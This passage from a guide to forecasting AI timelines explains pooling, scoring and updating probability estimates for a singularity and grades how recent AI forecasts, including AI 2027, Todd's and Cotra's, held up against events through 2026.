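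Whether the 40 percent hazard also applies to later years depends on the reasons behind it. Four years at that rate would give about an 80 percent chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030. But suppose the forecaster sees a 40 percent chance that the software feedback loop works, and thinks that if it does, superintelligence has a five in six chance of arriving in any given year. If it doesn't work, they expect no superintelligence for a long time. The chance for 2027 is then one in three. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, the chance that the loop works falls from 40 to 10 percent and the chance for 2028 is only about 8 percent, so the forecaster would have a strong reason to expect a much longer wait.

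### Allowing for a slowdown

Slowdowns differ so much that a single "slowdown" case can be misleading. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. Anthropic took a far smaller step in November, when it decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay.

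Lifland also looks at waiting periods, during which a company is not allowed to use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. To turn such delays into probabilities, suppose a forecaster gives TED-AI a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2028, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. Spread evenly over the thirteen months from early December 2026, that probability comes to about 0.13 percentage points per day.

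| Measure | Median delay | Illustrative chance of TED-AI before 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days | 49.7% |
| 14-day waiting period | About 4 weeks | 46% |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 3.5 to 5 months | 31 to 36% |

The first delay in the table is for dangerous capabilities in general, and the other two are for TED-AI. Lifland's estimate for the longest waiting period also generously assumes that the period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even if that delay moved Christiano's whole 2022 forecast five months later, his probability for either 2030 or 2040 would fall by less than one percentage point, because he spread his probability over decades.

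An unconditional forecast can weight several policies by how likely they are. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Policy | Chance of the policy | Singularity by end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effective slowdown | 50% | 25% | 70% |
| Delays of a few months | 35% | 20% | 68% |
| International deal that holds until about 2040 | 15% | 1% | 10% |
| All cases together | 100% | 20% | 60% |

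If the deal were twice as likely, and "no effective slowdown" less likely by the same amount, the totals would fall to 16 percent for 2030 and 51 percent for 2040. The 2040 forecast therefore depends heavily on politics, which most models of AI progress leave out.

These conditional probabilities do not show how much good a slowdown would do. Governments are more likely to act if AI is advancing quickly, so more of the cases with a slowdown will be dangerous ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes the same problem with elections. A bad economy may cause one party to win and then continue after the election, so a forecast linking that party's victory to a bad economy does not show that the party caused it.

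The effect can be large enough to make a policy that works well look almost useless. Suppose that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that governments intervene in 60 percent of the fast cases but only 10 percent of the slow ones. Intervening cuts the chance of a singularity by 2030 from 40 to 15 percent in the fast cases, and from 2 to 1 percent in the slow ones. A correct forecast would then be 13 percent if governments intervene and 14 percent if they don't. But if they always intervened, the chance would be 8 percent, compared with 21 percent if they never did.

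### Combining other people's estimates

Suppose one adviser gives a singularity by 2030 a 15 percent chance and another gives it 50 percent. The simplest way to combine them is to take the average, 32.5 percent. The main alternative is the geometric mean of their odds. 15 percent is odds of 0.176 to 1, and 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1. The geometric mean is the square root of the product of 0.176 and 1, which gives odds of 0.42 to 1, or a probability of 29.6 percent.

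The simple average is right when the two numbers come from assumptions that can't both be true and the forecaster thinks each is equally likely to be true. It also suits someone who believes one of two experts is right but has no idea which. The policy table uses a weighted version of this average.

The geometric mean of odds is usually better when both advisers have considered everything they know and each may know something the other does not. It gives the same result whether the advisers update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are combined. Suppose both advisers learn something that triples their odds. Their probabilities become 35 and 75 percent, and the geometric mean of the new odds gives 56 percent, the same as tripling the odds of the combined 29.6 percent. Simple averaging gives 55 percent if the advisers update first and 59 percent if their forecasts are combined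 first. These two answers agree only if the forecaster also gives more weight to the adviser whose forecast made the new evidence more likely.

The choice of averaging method matters much more when one estimate is extreme. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AGI a 1 percent chance by 2030. Combining that with a 50 percent estimate gives 25.5 percent by simple average and 9.1 percent by geometric mean of the odds. The lower result makes sense if the forecasters who said 1 percent had strong evidence, but it could be badly wrong if they were overconfident. Nobody has a record of forecasting singularities that would justify giving an extreme estimate so much influence, so the simple average is safer when the estimates are this far apart.

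The two methods differ by only three points for estimates of 15 and 50 percent. Checking that both advisers mean the same event, date and policy usually matters more. Advisers who have influenced each other should also get less weight than independent ones.

### Recording and updating

A useful record includes the exact question, the date, the three percentiles, any assumption about slowdowns and the main reasons. The date is easy to forget, as Christiano's 2023 interview showed. The record also states in advance what evidence would make the forecaster reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking longer timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. If METR's trend continues, AI could reach the first milestone between mid-2027 and early 2028.

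New evidence then changes the odds. For example, a forecast of 7.5 percent rises to about 24 percent after evidence that is four times as likely if a singularity will happen by 2030 as if it won't. Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice at this stage, such as by treating METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace and a forecast based on that estimate as separate reasons to update.

Forecasters should not expect new evidence to raise or lower their estimate on average. Someone whose estimate is 20 percent might think there is a one in four chance that a repeat of METR's study will raise it to 50 percent. They should then expect any other result to lower it to 10 percent, because 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10 = 20. If they think the study could only raise their estimate, their current estimate is too low.

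### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the most common way to grade a probability. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 15 percent scores 0.02 if the event does not happen and 0.72 if it does, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is 15 percent expects an average score of 0.128 if they report 15 percent and 0.138 if they report 5 percent.

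A score means little unless you know how hard the questions were. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports a score of 0.101 for the best AI model in its 2025 test, but anyone could do better on questions with obvious answers. Scores are most useful for comparing people or methods on the same questions. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.116 and the simple average 0.122. When each person's forecast counted equally, regardless of its age, those scores worsened to 0.130 and 0.138. Giving recent forecasts more weight therefore helped more than choosing the better kind of average.

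Whether a singularity happens by 2030 is a single outcome, which can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If none happens, the person who gave 15 percent will have assigned that outcome 1.7 times the probability that the person who gave 50 percent did. If one does happen, the person who gave 50 percent will have assigned it 3.3 times the probability that the other did. Either result would be mild evidence about who was better informed, but it wouldn't refute either number. It would take about 200 independent forecasts of 15 percent to tell with reasonable confidence if such events really happened 10 or 20 percent of the time instead.

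The forecaster can get more feedback by predicting nearer events, such as METR's time horizon a year from now or next year's spending on chips. A good record on those questions is a reason to trust their judgment about AI progress, but it is weaker evidence that they understand how quickly the physical economy would respond.

### Betting on a singularity

Real bets encourage people to think carefully, but, as with prediction markets, anyone who expects a singularity has little reason to make a normal bet on one. A sceptic can partly solve this problem by paying the other person first, for example $100 now in return for a larger sum at the end of 2030 if there has been no singularity. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a sceptic who puts the probability of a singularity at 15 percent should want at least $143 back. Someone who puts it at 50 percent should be willing to repay up to $243, so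 any amount in between looks like a good deal to both.

This bet is almost the same as a loan. Repaying $143 after four years is equivalent to paying about 9 percent interest a year, and repaying $243 to about 25 percent. If the person who expects a singularity can borrow from a bank at a lower rate, they have no reason to accept the bet, however likely they think a singularity is. The sceptic also has to trust the borrower to repay, even though the borrower may have spent the money expecting never to repay it.

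Another option is to bet on an earlier sign, such as falling employment in office work. But employment may not fall soon enough after AGI arrives. A forecaster might see a 25 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027, and a 25 percent chance that AI takes over half of office work within three years of AGI's arrival. If the two are independent, the chance that AI takes over half of office work by the end of 2030 by this route is only about 6 percent. The forecaster could therefore refuse a three-to-one bet on employment without contradicting the 25 percent forecast for AGI.

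### Using AI forecasting systems

AI systems can now do much of this work. They usually combine a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude with software that searches for information, divides the question into parts and averages several answers. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench's questions cover data series, such as economic statistics, and events that people trade on or forecast online.

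Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing new AI systems with superforecasters who had last made forecasts for the test in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, adds that luck or leaks of the answers into the AI's sources could still explain the claimed parity.

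A more direct comparison supports the institute's conclusion. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. De Neufville, a human forecaster, had argued a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now thinks it is close, though he has also been working with an AI forecasting company.

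We can learn little from these results about a singularity by 2040. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for questions taken from prediction markets. Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten that price. A system can therefore do very well by staying close to the market price, but there is no trustworthy market price for a singularity by 2040.

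AI systems are also weak on conditional questions. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is now studying cause and effect with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on. This lets them find the correct answer to a causal question, which they can never do in the real world. AI systems also have particular trouble forecasting AI progress, which both they and human forecasters have tended to underestimate.

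In Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading AI models estimate the risk that AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Their median is 0.47 percent by the end of 2030 and 6 percent by 2050, with individual forecasts for 2050 ranging from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. The models put the risk for the next twelve months at only 0.01 percent, so their 2030 forecast implies a yearly risk about fourteen times higher from then until the end of 2030. This increase could be reasonable if the forecasts assume much more powerful AI from late 2027, but anyone using the numbers should ask the models to explain it.

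Alexander's question about colds shows a similar problem. One AI system gave a 7 percent chance that colds would halve by 2040, and a second gave 8.8 percent, both close to the human superforecaster's estimate. The first system described halving colds as an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". If a singularity by 2040 is 40 percent likely, as Christiano guessed, the 7 percent can be right only if a singularity would halve colds less than one time in five. The system may have assigned a singularity a very low probability, or it may have left the possibility out. A person can check by first asking for the probability of a singularity and then for the forecast with and without one.

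## How accurate AI forecasts have been

Nobody can score a forecast of a singularity by 2030 yet, but most of the shorter-term AI forecasts that have come due since early 2025 were too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed eighteen months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The leaders' forecasts would have been fairly accurate if "six months" were read as six to eighteen months.

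Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A singularity would be an economic event, so this record limits what we can infer about one from forecasters' misses in other areas.

### Forecasts from 2024 and 2025

Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, and his review covers both his own forecasts and other people's. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competition programming.

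| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Early by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025 | Over a year |
| The same | Todd: 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | Over three years |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% at end of 2025 | Over a year |
| 80 percent time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 | 8 months |
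| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | At least 5 months |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers: median about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 | About 28 years |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the typical panelist's were further off. Other sources support the outcomes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40.7 percent. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 percent even on the benchmark's hardest tier. METR's measurement of Mythos in spring 2026 is consistent with the time-horizon result.

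The mathematics forecast was the least accurate. In a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024, AI researchers gave a median date of 2054 for AI solving problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, and it seems to have solved one of these seven in September. The respondents had not ruled this out, since a median of 2054 still allows some chance of a much earlier date. Todd had given it a 7 percent chance by December 2027, because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

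Todd attributes his forecasting errors to two mistakes. After AI progress sped up in 2024, he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise on hard benchmarks. A system that goes from 10 to 20 percent has improved about as much as one that goes from 2 to 4, but he tended to expect a score of 10 percent to rise next to 12. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his later forecasts were more accurate.

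A different group made a more accurate forecast with less information. In a survey that closed around the start of 2025, their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of that year was 40 percent, almost exactly right. They were too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use (forecast 60 percent, actual 72.6), and on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (forecast 62, actual 82). They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs (forecast 88, actual 81). Their FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was higher than the one Todd made months later for 2026, so the choice of forecasters can matter more than how recent the forecast is.

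Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts and the public did on a question about AI's skill at forecasting, the subject they knew best. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median LEAP forecasts for when AI would beat superforecasters' score on ForecastBench as 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Several AI systems had roughly matched that score by July 2026, so all three dates look late, but the superforecasters' date was the closest.

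### The 2022 tournament

The 2022 tournament provides a longer test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI's performance on tests, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
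|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Their better record on AI may therefore be partly due to experts' general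 optimism about their own fields.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend, and even the median of all their forecasts did not clearly beat it. The formula had an advantage because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Still, the result fits Todd's account of his own mistakes, which is that he would have done better on AI in 2025 if he had trusted the recent trend.

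### How AI 2027 has held up

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured how fast the world is moving through *AI 2027*, a scenario they co-wrote. They scored each numerical prediction for pace. A score of 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario. If progress that the scenario expected in two months took six, the score would be about 0.33. They averaged the scores within categories such as compute and then combined the categories.

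In February 2026 this method gave a pace of 58 to 66 percent, depending on the kind of average, and Lifland and Kokotajlo reported about 65 percent. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given 75 or 84 percent, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, which they considered less informative than direct signs of what AI could do.

By August their range was 70 to 90 percent. New data explains part of the increase, but the group had also stopped counting some old predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72 to 85 percent by then, but the best real system reached only 74.5 percent. Dropping a miss that large raises the average even if AI has not sped up.

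In the scenario, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75 percent of that pace, this would take 28 months (21 / 0.75), until August 2027. A pace of 70 to 90 percent gives dates from March to October 2027, and 60 percent gives March 2028. These dates assume a constant pace. In August, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for an Automated Coder earlier by only one month because of the grading.

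Results differed widely between measures. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Since Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, that gap put reality nearly three months ahead of the scenario. The 80 percent time horizon scored 1.04 in February against one version of the scenario's curve, but 0.66 against the group's originally published version, which contained an error.

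AI's effect on the speed of research had one of the lowest scores. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders attributed this mostly to the group having lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Less than three months after the August grading, the same group put the acceleration from AI five months ahead of the scenario because of METR's report. Such a large change probably reflects how little outsiders could measure in August. Research speed is also the measure that matters most for an intelligence explosion, so the 70 to 90 percent figure deserves less weight than its precision suggests.

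Some of the scenario's political predictions for mid-2026 were wrong. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects. The largest numerical error was in the prediction of public attention to AI, though the group suspects that it chose a poor survey question to measure that attention.

### Cotra's graded predictions

Cotra records forecasts at the start of each year, and her errors have changed direction. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that her 2025 predictions were too high for almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her revenue forecast was far too low, as she expected leading AI companies to be earning about $17 billion a year by December 2025 and they were earning $30.5 billion. Part of that error may come from the survey's starting figure of $4.5 billion. A friend of hers estimated 2024 revenue at about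 $6.4 billion, which would mean that revenue grew less than fivefold instead of nearly sevenfold.

For 2026 she listed five tasks that she thought AI had an 80 percent chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with a 20 percent chance. In mid-August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored them early:

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
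| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*: not done |
| Organising events | A child's birthday party: unclear | A wedding with 100 guests: far off |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film: on track | A festival-quality film of over ten minutes: possible by December |
| Designing games | A passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | An excellent ten-hour text adventure: not done |
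| Mathematics | The Olympiad's hardest problem: done | A paper for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

Cotra estimates that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted, but her probabilities may still turn out to be well calibrated. She expected AI to manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, and the August results are consistent with that.

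Her forecast for Epoch AI's index also looks good. She predicted that the top score would rise from 154 to 169 during 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by September. At the usual rate of about 15 points a year, the top score would be close to 170 by the end of December. Astra scored 170 on mathematics alone and 164 on software engineering, so someone who relies on an accurate forecast of the average can still be badly wrong about one field.

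### Predictions that came too early

Famous predictions have done much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 prominent ones, of which five had settled by September. Only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025. The other four all came too early:

- Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
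- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code in 2025
- OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The ledger is a deliberate selection of the most widely publicized predictions, so its success rate of one in five is not typical of AI forecasts. Whether Altman's prediction failed is also debatable. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that general-purpose agents struggled to attract users in 2025, but Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in over $500 million a year by that September.

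Anthropic expected what it calls powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, so its prediction can soon be checked. A year ago, Redwood Research thought that timeline very unlikely. Anthropic's forecast looked about two years ahead. Under Todd's rule, a forecast can take up to three times its original length to come true, which would put powerful AI as late as about 2031. But the rule is based on much shorter predictions and may not apply to this one.

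Older forecasts have not consistently underestimated the speed of AI progress. In the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their predictions with events and judged them "just right" overall. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

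Economic effects have also lagged recently. People used AI for 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4 percent most forecasters had expected, but Todd found no large effect on GDP or employment. One reason may be that AI still can't do much of the work people are paid for. In April, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cited findings that AI was failing at more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects.

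### Whether benchmark accuracy carries over to a singularity

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions and their views about long-term risks. This is only an indirect test for AI timelines, because many of the short-range questions were about climate or weapons, and the long-term ones were about catastrophes by 2100. Still, the result does not support the idea that people who forecast the next three years most accurately also know more about the next fifteen. Hadshar also notes that there is little evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to technical subjects or distant dates.

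The economic record is a more direct reason for caution. Forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities, but GDP has not similarly surprised them. One plausible reason is that economic effects come later, as Christiano expected in 2022 when he described a long wait followed by a short one. Another is that the benchmarks may mostly measure skills that do little to raise output by themselves. Cotra's caveat supports this second explanation, because she chose her milestones partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. The first explanation would imply an earlier singularity, while the second would hardly change the expected date.

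Suppose a forecaster expected automated AI research in 2030 and an economy that doubles every year or two in 2038. If AI's abilities now seem to be a year ahead of schedule, the dates move to 2029 and 2037. The eight-year gap stays the same because it depends on factories, power stations and regulation, and benchmark results don't show that forecasters were wrong about those.

### Whether the errors are independent

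Many forecasts missed, but for only a few reasons. FrontierMath, MATH, the Olympiad and the open problems all involve mathematics. Most of the forecasts in Todd's review also covered the same eighteen months, and many were too low because the faster trend that began in 2024 continued.

How strongly the tournament favours the experts depends on whether its four AI results were independent. If they were, multiplying the probabilities in the table implies that the experts gave all four a 0.2 percent chance of happening and the superforecasters gave them 0.003 percent, which favours the experts by about 65 to 1. If all four had a single cause, they would count as roughly one result. The experts gave the outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent and the superforecasters gave them 9.7 percent, which favours the experts by only 2.5 to 1. The right ratio lies between these two, but probably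 much closer to 2.5 to 1, because better language models produced all four results.

Forecasters may also share errors because they influence one another. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Cotra and Carlsmith had both revised their estimates in the same direction as opinion around them. The reader thought social pressure might have affected their original numbers, without any intent to mislead. Cotra had made a similar admission in 2022 about concern for her reputation. If the reader is right, forecasters who collectively expected progress to be too slow in 2024 could overcorrect together in 2026.

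### Correcting for past mistakes

A forecaster whose predicted dates have repeatedly been too late might reasonably expect the current ones to be too late as well. If so, they should move their dates earlier by more than the latest evidence alone suggests, because a good forecast should not have a predictable error.

Forecasters risk correcting the same mistake twice. Suppose someone expected AI to reach a three-hour time horizon in December, but it did so in April. They should start their next forecast from the new measurement and reconsider how fast the horizon is doubling. Those changes may remove the whole error. A further correction makes sense only if their forecasts tend to underestimate the pace of progress even after both updates.

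People who update carefully show little sign of this tendency. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt found that forecasters had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in the year to mid-2022. He then made his own forecasts for the following year and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both close to the middle.

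Automatically adjusting for past errors would have misled other forecasters. Cotra was too optimistic about most benchmarks in 2025, but lowering her 2026 forecasts to compensate would have worsened her time horizon prediction, which already looked too low by March. The AI Futures Project's February grading of 65 percent likewise seemed to justify later dates, but nine months later the group moved its dates sharply earlier. Cotra had given a 10 percent chance to nearly full automation of AI research by the end of 2026. In August, she declined to raise such estimates automatically just because easier milestones had arrived early. Tadepalli thinks the November revisions went too far and calls them "suspiciously asymmetric".

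How much forecasters should correct for past misses depends on how many separate mistakes caused them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster would give a singularity by 2030 a 30 percent chance if they knew they had a lasting tendency to underestimate the speed of AI progress, and a 15 percent chance if they knew they didn't. They start out thinking there is a 20 percent chance they have this tendency, which would make all their misses underestimates instead of half. After five independent misses, all underestimates, that chance rises to 89 percent and their forecast to 28 percent. If the five misses had a single cause, the chance rises only to 33 percent and the forecast to 20 percent.

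The smaller correction is appropriate for most people who already assume the faster trend. Someone still relying on a 2022 forecast should change it more, mostly by replacing old measurements with current ones.
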